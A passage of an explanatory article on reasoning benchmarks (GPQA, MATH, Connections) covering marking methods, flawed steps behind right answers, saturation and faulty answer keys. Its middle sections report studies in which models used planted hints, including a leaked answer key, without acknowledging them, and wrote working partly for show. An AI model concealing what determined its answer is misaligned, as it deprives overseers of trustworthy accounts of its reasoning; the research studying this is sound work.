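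Chen also found that 18 models all failed on 10 of the 79 questions for which every model's answer was available, while almost no question in the multiple-choice version was missed by every model. Guessing alone would make such questions rare in the multiple-choice version, since 18 models guessing independently among four options would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes GPQA's options less helpful without removing them. It combines the twenty options from five questions in the same branch of science into one list and asks the model to match each question to its answer. Random matching gets all five right once in 1,860,480 tries (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), which is not far from the odds of guessing a Connections grid. With five separate four-option questions, random guessing gets all five right once in 1,024 tries.

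| Model | Own four options | List of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.9% |

Eltahir and colleagues interpret the difference as the credit a model had received for eliminating wrong options. Gemini 3.6 Flash and gpt-oss-120b had looked equally good, but they differ on this measure. The models answered with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the figures are weak evidence of how reasoning models perform at full effort.

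The new format also reduces the benefit of guessing less than it seems to. In theory, a guesser now gets 5% of the questions right instead of 25%, but a model can often tell which options belong to which question, since a temperature can't be the answer to a question about the name of a compound. When Eltahir and colleagues used the same format with questions about reading passages, models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time. A model that could always identify those four options but knew nothing else would still score 25%. That may be why the score of Gemma 3 12B, which was barely above chance with four options, hardly fell.

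### Why testers keep the four options

Marking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing two letters, and no one can dispute the result. Free answers need a judge, and the result can depend heavily on how many judges must accept an answer. Chen's count of questions that all 18 models got wrong was 3 when one judge's acceptance was enough, 10 when a majority of the panel had to accept an answer, and 19 when the judges had to be unanimous.

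Cost is a weaker argument against answer matching than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that testing 17 models this way cost no more than multiple choice, because the models' shorter replies saved about as much as the judge cost. On GPQA Diamond, recent language models acting as judges agreed with human markers about as well as two human markers agreed with each other. But Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the judge, for instance by giving several answers at once. They recommend also publishing multiple-choice scores, since a model that excels only when another model marks it deserves suspicion.

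Removing the options also eliminates more than a third of GPQA's Diamond questions, and a smaller test gives less precise scores. A fixed list of options is useful for the oversight experiments GPQA was intended for, because two debaters can each defend one of them.

### Checking a boxed answer

MATH has no answer options, so it avoids these problems, but its marking program has to check whether two expressions are equal. The original program does no algebra, so it can reject a correct answer that is written differently from the key. A program can also miss an answer that the model doesn't put in a box.

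Chandak and colleagues checked how closely different methods of marking agree, using answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest level of MATH. Their standard was Math-Verify, a program that tests expressions for equality by fixed rules. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

> π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The adjustment for chance is necessary because a marker who accepted every answer from a model with 70% accuracy would be right 70% of the time without checking anything.

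| Method of marking | Agreement with Math-Verify (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, comparing with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, comparing with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, without the key | 0.72 |
| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Qwen2.5-7B solved about half of these problems, so a π of 0.97 means that the small Qwen3 model and Math-Verify disagreed on roughly 1.5% of the answers. Two such different checkers would be unlikely to agree so often if either made many mistakes of its own. The comparison can't reveal correct answers that both reject, and any mistake by Math-Verify counts against the Qwen3 model. An error rate of this size is small for a model that solves half the problems, but it matters more for OpenAI's best reasoning models of 2025, which missed only about 2% of MATH-500.

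Similar total scores can hide differences on individual problems. In the version in the fourth row of the table, the model had to accept the correct option and reject all the others. It scored about 50%, almost the same as the 52% it got for free answers, but a π of 0.43 at these scores means that the two methods gave different results on more than a quarter of the problems. The totals were close only because the errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. They did not cancel out with ordinary multiple choice, where the score was much higher and 85% of the differences were problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them.

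The format of the prompt can affect a MATH score far more than the choice between two good checkers. In Wu and colleagues' tests, switching from chat format to plain text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by more than 20 points. If two checkers grade 1.5% of the answers differently, switching between them can change a score by at most 1.5 points.

MATH requires the model to produce the answer itself, so guessing rarely helps, and a good checker can mark the answers with almost no effort. But the test can include only problems with a short answer that a program can recognise, which rules out proofs.

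### The fourth group comes free

In Connections, the solver builds the answer from words in the grid, so random guessing scores near zero. But each group the solver finds makes the rest easier, and after three groups, the four words left must be the fourth. Extended Connections prevents this by adding up to four extra words, so the solver also has to decide which words to leave out. The table shows how many solutions remain possible, assuming all four extra words are present.

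| Groups already found | Original | With four extra words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,627,625 | 12,730,843,125 |
| One | 5,775 | 10,510,500 |
| Two | 35 | 17,325 |
| Three | 1 | 70 |

If the sample grid from the first section also contained LAMP, CLOUD, SPOON and VIOLIN, a player who had found the trees, sports and advice groups would have eight words left and need a reason to choose GOLF, LEAF, TIP and ZING.

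The scoring rule matters as much as the extra words. Suppose a solver has a 70% chance of finding each group, never proposes a wrong one, and gets a quarter of the credit for each group. In the original version, a solver that finds three groups also gets the fourth by elimination.

| | Whole puzzles solved | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| With extra words | 24% | 70% |
| Original | 65% | 80% |

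This solver is equally good in all four cases. Real solvers differ because finding one group makes the next easier, and a wrong group uses words that other groups need. The example still shows why a whole-puzzle score on one version can't be compared with a partial-credit score on another, and that partial credit reduces the effect of the free group from 41 points to 10. Partial credit hardly helps a guesser, who would get an average of 0.2%.

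Repeated attempts can help a great deal near the end of a game. A player who has found two groups without a mistake and guesses how to divide the other eight words has a 1 in 35 chance, or 3%, of being right on a single attempt. The newspaper's rules allow four attempts before the game is lost, which raises the chance to 11%.

When two groups remain, the "One away!" message further raises the chance of winning by guessing. After a wrong guess, 34 ways to divide the words remain. If the message appears, only 16 are still possible, and if it doesn't, only 18 are. A player who uses this information optimally wins in 15 cases out of 35, or 43%, without understanding either group. This takes some reasoning about the feedback but none about the words. A model that plays with hints can therefore score higher than it would in a single attempt, even if it knows no more about the puzzle.

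Tests that allow only one attempt and add extra words to the grid remove most of this help but keep the format's main advantage. The model has to find the groups itself, as it has to find the answer to a MATH problem, but it can only use words already in the grid. The marking program therefore only needs to check whether the same four words appear together in the key, not whether two differently written answers mean the same thing.

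## 2025 and 2026: whether a right answer shows sound reasoning

Testers usually mark only the final answer on GPQA, MATH and Connections, but a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. A model can reach the right answer through a faulty step, as with the rounding shortcut in the first section. It can also write flawless steps that had little to do with how it got the answer, like a pupil who copies a neighbour's result and then writes out a proper derivation. Such steps have low faithfulness, which is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer.

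A careful reader can find a faulty step in a chain of thought, but reading alone won't reveal that the chain is unfaithful. To detect that, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought includes the change that altered the answer.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models and marked the earliest wrong step in each. In one solution, a model had to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. It correctly subtracted 360° to get 208°, but its third step used the false rule that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of 152. The experts stopped at the first error because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong one.

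About half of the solutions ended in the right answer. The table shows how many of those contained a wrong step. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are collections of olympiad-level problems.

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning rose with difficulty for all the models, and no model did notably worse than the others. Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same rise within MATH in 2022. A drop in sound solutions can explain much of it, even if the model is no more careless on hard problems. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts reach the right answer by a flawed route. If another 80% reach it by sound reasoning, flawed solutions make up 6% of the right answers. If only another 5% do, flawed solutions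 make up half.

This also means that the 18.8% is out of date for the best models, which now solve nearly all of MATH. Even for the models of 2024 it is a rough figure. The experts counted a missing justification as an error, which raises it. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few readers agreed on them, which probably lowers it by removing a disproportionate number of flawed solutions. Among the MATH solutions they kept, the first three readers agreed on 92% of the sound ones but only 59% of the flawed ones.

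In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested produced some flawed solutions with right answers, on MATH and on harder problem sets, even though the people checking the solutions could ignore slips that did not affect the answer. Generating many solutions and using a reward model to choose the best did not reduce the problem. Scores were most inflated when a problem counted as solved if any one of many attempts got the right answer.

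Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured this inflation in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained by rewarding right final answers. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the model scored 31 points higher when only the answer had to be right than when the reasoning also had to be sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts. MATH-500 scores usually come from a single attempt, which gives a model far fewer chances to reach a right answer by luck.

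### How a flawed solution comes out right

Mang and colleagues also had four people examine the small model's flawed solutions to problems from MATH-500 and three other sets. They sorted 131 flaws into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a necessary check | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
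| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing the right value after some confused working | 21 |
| Convenient assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

A student might lose one mark for a missing check for zero. A miracle step is more serious because the working before it doesn't lead to the answer. To investigate where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 6% of the time.

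Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of these answers, but say they have not proved it. Some of the lists of candidate answers look more like rough estimates. For a problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 808 and 810. A model that remembered the answer should not produce so many alternatives, so it may have worked out part of the solution without writing anything down.

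Stronger models make these mistakes too. The researchers chose 32 questions on which all of the small model's right answers had been unsound. GPT-5 reached 29 right answers, 4 of them by unsound reasoning. The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These questions are unusually tempting, so the rates on MATH as a whole must be much lower. But o4-mini scores about 98% on MATH-500, and that score gave no warning that nearly half of its right answers here would be unsound. (Training can help: rewarding the small model for sound working cut its miracle steps by 71%.)

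### Hints in the question

To test faithfulness, researchers can give a model a hint that is an improper reason to choose an answer, then check whether its chain of thought acknowledges using the hint. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a mostly easier test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports a larger version of the experiment.

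Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 300 from MMLU. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the model had relied on the hint. Written hints caused a switch in about a third of the runs.

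| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

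Overall, the models acknowledged hints in 69.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so most often, in 89.9% of cases, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, in 39.7%. A model's size did not predict its rate well. Young suggests that models may more readily discuss hints that involve cheating because their training encourages them to flag ethical violations.

Some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the hints, since a model that is unsure can give a different answer on a second run. Young's sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, produced just 186 switches, a rough estimate of how many happen by chance. If that many happen by chance under every hint, the model had nothing to acknowledge in 29% of the "earlier conversation" cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The rate for the stolen answer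 key would rise only from 79% to 84%.

The method of judging matters even more. A second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted 97.3% of the chains as acknowledging the professor, whereas Claude counted 53.9%. Nearly all the chains evidently mentioned the professor, but many then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. For DeepSeek R1, Young's overall rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The exact percentages therefore mean little outside their own experiment, but both experiments found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

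Non-reasoning models are more likely to leave out the influence of a cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence on its MMLU answers 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. But users may not see the chain of thought. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero.

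These experiments show that a model can give a convincing scientific argument for an answer it took from somewhere else. They don't cast doubt on GPQA scores, because normal GPQA prompts contain no hints.

Unfaithfulness also occurs without planted hints, though reasoning models seem much less prone to it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both. It based one answer on a comparison of hemispheres and the other on the claim that "south of" had no useful meaning for places so far apart. GPT-4o mini gave systematically contradictory answers to 13.5% of the pairs, R1 to 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget,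 to 0.04%.

### Does difficulty make the working more faithful?

A model that already has its answer can write a chain of thought that doesn't reflect how it reached that answer. This is harder to do on a question that the model can't answer without working through it, so GPQA should produce more faithful chains than an easier test. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Reasoning Theater*, where they compared GPQA Diamond with a corrected version of MMLU, using R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

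The researchers tried to predict each final answer from the first part of the chain of thought in three ways. They used a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the chain short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had another language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed a conclusion. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference in how the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so some of that model's working on GPQA may still have been for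 show. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but 30% on GPQA, at similar accuracy.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They inserted a false step into a chain of thought, for instance one that relabelled option A as B, and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful if it either explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were faithful in 46% to 58% of cases on GPQA and 49% to 68% on factual MMLU questions. Every model was less faithful on GPQA than on MMLU, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

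Both results can be right, because Boppana and colleagues tested whether a model needs its chain as a whole, while Xiong and colleagues tested whether its conclusion depends on one particular step. A model may need a long chain to answer a hard question and still ignore some of the steps in it. Models are also less sure of their GPQA answers, so an interruption may change the conclusion for reasons unrelated to the false step, which would count as unfaithful under Xiong and colleagues' measure. The probe experiment is better evidence on whether models need to reason to answer GPQA questions, and it is consistent with OpenAI's models scoring higher on GPQA with more reasoning effort.

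### The reason for a Connections group

Samadarshi and colleagues judged the models' explanations as well as their groups. Their categorical reasoning score counts the groups for which a model found all four words and gave the right reason.

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right reason for 87% of its correct groups, GPT-4o for 84%, Mistral Large 2 for 82%, Llama 3.1 405B for 81% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 76%. The models very rarely found and correctly explained all four groups in a puzzle, which would make sense if they often got the last group by elimination.

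The researchers also ranked the models' results by kind of knowledge, with synonyms and other semantic relations best and groups that combine form and meaning worst. This ranking, too, counts only groups with the right reason, so a low score on wordplay could mean that a model missed the groups or that it found them but gave the wrong reason. Llama slightly outscored GPT-4o on the two hardest kinds, multiword expressions and groups that combine form and meaning, although GPT-4o solved more puzzles overall.

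None of the five was a reasoning model, so these figures can't be applied to o1 and its successors. The check also tests only whether the model's stated reason is sound, not whether the model used that reason to find the group. A model could put four words together because they were the only ones left, then notice what they have in common and give the official reason.

### What comes with the answer key

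All three tests supply something beyond the answer that a checker can use:

| Test | Supplied with each item | What it helps to check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Worked solution | Each step | Someone good at competition mathematics |
| GPQA | Expert's explanation | The main facts and the argument | A specialist in the field |
| Connections | Category name | The reason for each group | Almost any fluent reader |

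MATH allows the most thorough check of a model's reasoning. Each step should follow from the problem and the steps before it, so a checker can verify a solution that takes a different route from the official one. Checking is still slow. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solutions because even people with doctoral-level training hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem.

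A step in a GPQA answer often depends on an outside fact, such as how a compound reacts, and the expert's explanation may not mention that fact if the model took another route. The checker then has to know the field. This is the oversight problem GPQA was designed to study, and it applies to the model's working as much as to its answer. Connections is the easiest to check but reveals the least about the solver's reasoning, since a category name can't show how the solver avoided the red herrings.

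Testers could have a weaker model check the reasoning, but reasoning from more accurate models doesn't seem to be easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took chains of thought from 12 open models on MATH, GPQA and law-school admission puzzles. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each chain and recorded how often the small models then answered correctly. Chains from more accurate models tended to help slightly less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh of the 12 for how much its chains helped, though Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate. In mathematics and logic, how much a chain helped was some guide to whether a weak model could verify it, but it was less of a guide when the reasoning depended on facts.

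### Can new problems settle the matter?

One reply is that the written working doesn't matter much, because if a model keeps giving right answers to problems it has never seen, its internal computation must be sound, whatever it writes.

The reply is right about crude shortcuts. In the first section's problem about multiples of 12, dividing the upper limit by 3 and rounding gave the correct count for 100, but that shortcut works for only a third of all upper limits. It would give the correct count for all of five randomly chosen new limits only once in 243 tries, so a short series of new problems would almost certainly expose it.

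Arcuschin and colleagues tested subtler shortcuts on the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They looked for right answers that depended on a clearly illogical step the model did not acknowledge. To rule out memorised solutions, they included the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Their procedure flagged 17 solutions to the 2024 problems, and manual review confirmed 14.

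One of these problems is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. But it tried only one set of values for *n* = 2, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. A proof has to rule out all solutions for every *n* above 1, for example by showing that any solution would lead to a smaller one, since positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever.

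Claude may have guessed well, which is a simpler explanation than that it did the proof internally and failed to write it down. Competition problems tend to have neat answers, and when small cases suggest that only *n* = 1 works, that is usually true. Guessing from small cases would also work on many new competition problems, because the same kind of people write them. It would fail on problems from elsewhere, where nobody has arranged for the answer to be neat.

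The shortcuts don't seem to be random. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% also contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified their own steps as illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. Reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers.

A right answer to a new problem is good evidence of sound reasoning only if the likely shortcuts would give a wrong answer. The hard versions of MATH problems by Huang and colleagues meet this condition because the method that solves the original problem fails on them. Extended Connections meets it fairly well because its extra words prevent a solver from getting the last group by elimination. GPQA meets it least well because solvers can rule out wrong options on new questions as well as old ones.

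Even sound computation would not guarantee that a model's written working is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much models' steps and answers depended on earlier text that did not logically support them. On mathematics and on questions that require several facts, models with less faithful answers were consistently less certain, but unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A high score is therefore little help in deciding, without an answer key, whether to believe a model's account of how it reached its conclusion.

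## 2026: scores near the maximum and errors in the answer keys

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, or about seven wrong answers out of 198 questions. The best MATH-500 score in OpenAI's public collection is 98.2%, from o4-mini in 2025. On Extended Connections, the top score in Mazur's results as of December 2025 was 96.8, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

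Evaluators have been retiring GPQA and MATH. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models and keeps the old results as an archive, last updated on September 1. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA from its index of model ability. One of the replacements, GDP.pdf, has questions about long professional documents and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 as legacy tests.

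Epoch AI thinks benchmarks are obsolete if their tasks are all text-only, easy to mark and doable by a human expert in a few hours. It suggests giving up at least one of these features. In one of its trials, staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right.

### How far apart do two top models have to be?

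The standard error of a score shrinks near the maximum, but so does the room for models to differ.

| Test | Items | Best score | Value of one item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.3% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 98.2% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Extended Connections | 759 | 96.8 | 0.13 points | at most 0.6 points |

At a score of 95%, the standard error on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 points. The standard error for Connections is an upper limit because Mazur gives partial credit, and scores with a given average vary most when each puzzle earns either full credit or none.

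These errors measure how much a score might change with a different set of questions of the same kind, so running the same questions again doesn't reduce them. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on one reasoning setting and 96.1% on another. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, so both must be averages over several runs. Averaging removes some of the luck in each run, but the gap is less than half a question, which is too small to show which setting is better at science.

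Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. Five will all favour the same model by chance one time in 16, and six will do so one time in 32. By the usual 5% standard, a model therefore has to be at least six questions ahead, which is 3 points on Diamond and 1.2 points on MATH-500.

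A six-question lead is enough only if every disagreement favors the same model. If one model is right on nine of the questions where they disagree and the other is right on three, the lead is also six, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

In Vals AI's table, the top 15 models, from seven companies, are within 3 points of one another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is first with 95.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shares seventh place with 93.4%. On Artificial Analysis' broader index the same week, Claude Fable 5.1 came first and Google ranked seventh among companies.

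How a tester runs the questions can affect scores far more than these gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% in *The Metanym Game*, compared with 95.5% elsewhere, even after that study raised its reply limit to 8,192 tokens. Thirteen replies still had no readable answer and were counted as wrong. If all 13 had been right, the score would have been about 88%. The study also gave the model no separate reasoning mode. In Vals AI's runs, the model used an average of 7,690 tokens per question, so a limit of 8,192 leaves little room for harder questions. Whether a developer or an outsider runs the test hardly matters by comparison, since Epoch AI found that their GPQA scores mostly agree.

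### Looking for faulty questions

When the best models miss only a handful of questions, a few mistakes in the answer key can account for many of those misses. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong keys, and marking programs that reject a right answer because of its format. Some of the wrong keys it found were for problems about quantities that grow or shrink by a constant percentage. A machine that costs $1,000 and loses 10% of its value each year is worth $810 after two years. If the key is $800, from subtracting $100 twice, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

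Reading every question in a large benchmark takes too long, so the study's method starts from the pattern of models' answers. As Stanford AI Lab explains, if all the questions measure the same ability, a model that gets one right should be no less likely to get any other right, and each question should correlate positively with the total score. The method flags questions that break this pattern, such as those that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right. A language model checks each flagged question against the key and several sample answers, and human experts then review its verdicts. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

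*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a related method to 19,164 benchmark items, 165 of them from GPQA Diamond. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The method flagged 874 items (4.6%), including six of the Diamond questions (3.6%), so Diamond looks slightly cleaner than average.

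On the flagged Diamond questions, weaker models typically answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on the same option, which wasn't the one in the key. This pattern could mean that the key is wrong or that the question has a wrong option that attracts strong models. In the first section's question about *E. coli*, suppose that the strong models all choose IPTG and the key lists cyclic AMP. The statistics would look the same if the strong models chose cyclic AMP and the key listed IPTG, so only someone who knows the biology can tell whether the key is wrong. The study did not have people who could judge such questions reliably, so it treated all of Diamond's keys as correct. The errors in its six flagged questions are therefore only suspected.

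These methods also miss an error in the key when the question writer and every strong model share a common misconception, because the models' answers then match the wrong key.

A much higher estimate comes from 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a short news item about an audit of GPQA and two other tests. It reports that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong keys or several valid answers, and that these flaws explain why top models seemed stuck at 92% to 93% on Diamond. The best models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. The 12% is an upper figure for three tests, and the item gives no separate rate for Diamond.

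The jump to 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. A model with 93% on Diamond gets 184 questions right and 14 wrong. Deleting ten of those 14 raises its score to 184 out of 188, or 97.9%, whether or not the ten were flawed. An auditor who looks hardest at the questions models miss will therefore raise scores even by deleting good questions.

MATH probably has fewer wrong keys, because competition organisers and entrants had worked through its problems before they became a dataset. Its remaining errors may be mostly in the marking. o4-mini's score of 98.2% on MATH-500 means that nine of its answers were marked wrong. Chandak and colleagues found that two good answer checkers disagreed on about 1.5% of answers, which would be seven or eight problems on MATH-500. They used the hardest level of MATH and a much weaker model, so the rate for o4-mini is probably lower. Still, some of the nine answers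 may be correct, and confirming that would require reading them.

### Can a Connections key be wrong?

A GPQA key is wrong if it conflicts with the science. In Connections, the solver's task is to find the grouping the editor intended, so the key can't be wrong in quite that way. Even if a theme is loose or a player thinks a word barely fits it, the puzzle still has one solution as long as no other arrangement of the sixteen words works as well.

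Most complaints about a grid concern a single group that looks just as good as an official one. The social media group in the puzzle about conformists is of this kind, and it isn't a fault, because the words it leaves behind can't be grouped. A real fault requires a second complete solution. The simplest way to get one is a swap between two groups:

| Planets | Roman gods |
|---|---|
| EARTH | CUPID |
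| URANUS | JUNO |
| SATURN | VULCAN |
| MARS | MERCURY |

MARS and MERCURY are both planets and both gods, so they can change places, as can SATURN and MERCURY. A solver can't know which arrangement the editor chose, so it would be unfair to mark one of them wrong. An editor and a panel of testers check the newspaper's grids, so such cases should be rare. Extended Connections adds a risk because the newspaper's testers never checked the extra words, and one of them might happen to fit a group.

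Even a score of 96.8 doesn't show that these faults are very rare. Suppose a model solves every fair puzzle, and on an ambiguous one picks the official arrangement half the time. When it picks the other arrangement, two of its four groups are still right. If each group earns a quarter of the credit, the model loses a quarter of the credit on an ambiguous puzzle, on average. It would then score 96.8 if almost 13% of the puzzles were ambiguous. The true share must be well below that, because models also make ordinary mistakes.

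### Matching a faulty key

If faults did limit Diamond scores to 92% or 93%, 14 to 16 of its questions would have to be faulty. GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions, so it would have to match the answer key on about half or more of the faulty ones.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. Guessing on 15 faulty questions, with a one in four chance on each, would match the key about four times on average, and the chance of eight or more matches is under 2%. A strong model also wouldn't guess. If the key is wrong and another option is right, a model that can solve the question should choose the right option and be marked wrong.

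A model could have memorised the keys, mistakes included, and Diamond's questions have been available long enough for that. But a model could also match a faulty key without having seen it, partly because many faults don't change the answer. One GPQA question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although strictly only channels, the processes that change a state, have such operators. A physicist would object to the wording but could still find the intended answer by checking which option meets the conditions for Kraus operators.

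A model may also have learned the mistakes that question writers tend to make. After training on enough textbooks, it could recognise a question that calls for a simplified textbook rule and give the expected answer even where the rule doesn't strictly apply. This would raise its GPQA score without making it better at science, and could make it worse if it gave the same answer to a researcher who needed the correct one.

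The simplest explanation is that fewer than 15 questions ever had unusable answer keys. The estimate relied on an apparent ceiling of 92% to 93%, which several models have since passed. Scores had stalled there for a while, perhaps because the last questions were hard.

The best score also limits how many seriously faulty questions there can be. If neither knowledge nor common sense points to the keyed answer, a model that hasn't memorised the key will miss the question about three-quarters of the time. With seven misses in total, there can be only about ten questions of this kind, or 5% of the set, and fewer if some of the seven were the model's own mistakes. The six suspect questions among 165 fit within this limit, since the same rate would give about seven in the full set. An audit that counts every ambiguous phrase could produce a much higher figure without contradicting either estimate.

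So the last few points on Diamond depend on answering hard questions, answering bad questions and correctly guessing what a question writer meant. A model that goes from 94% to 96% may have improved at any of these.

### Three kinds of difficulty

MATH is difficult because a solution needs many correct steps, GPQA because it requires rare knowledge, and Connections because obvious associations are misleading. The first full version of o1 scored above 90 on both MATH and the original Connections benchmark, but only 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues that GPQA "was only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after it came out, whereas some supposedly hard mathematics tests were saturated as soon as o1 appeared. He thinks GPQA lasted longer because of the expensive work of having experts review and attempt each other's questions.

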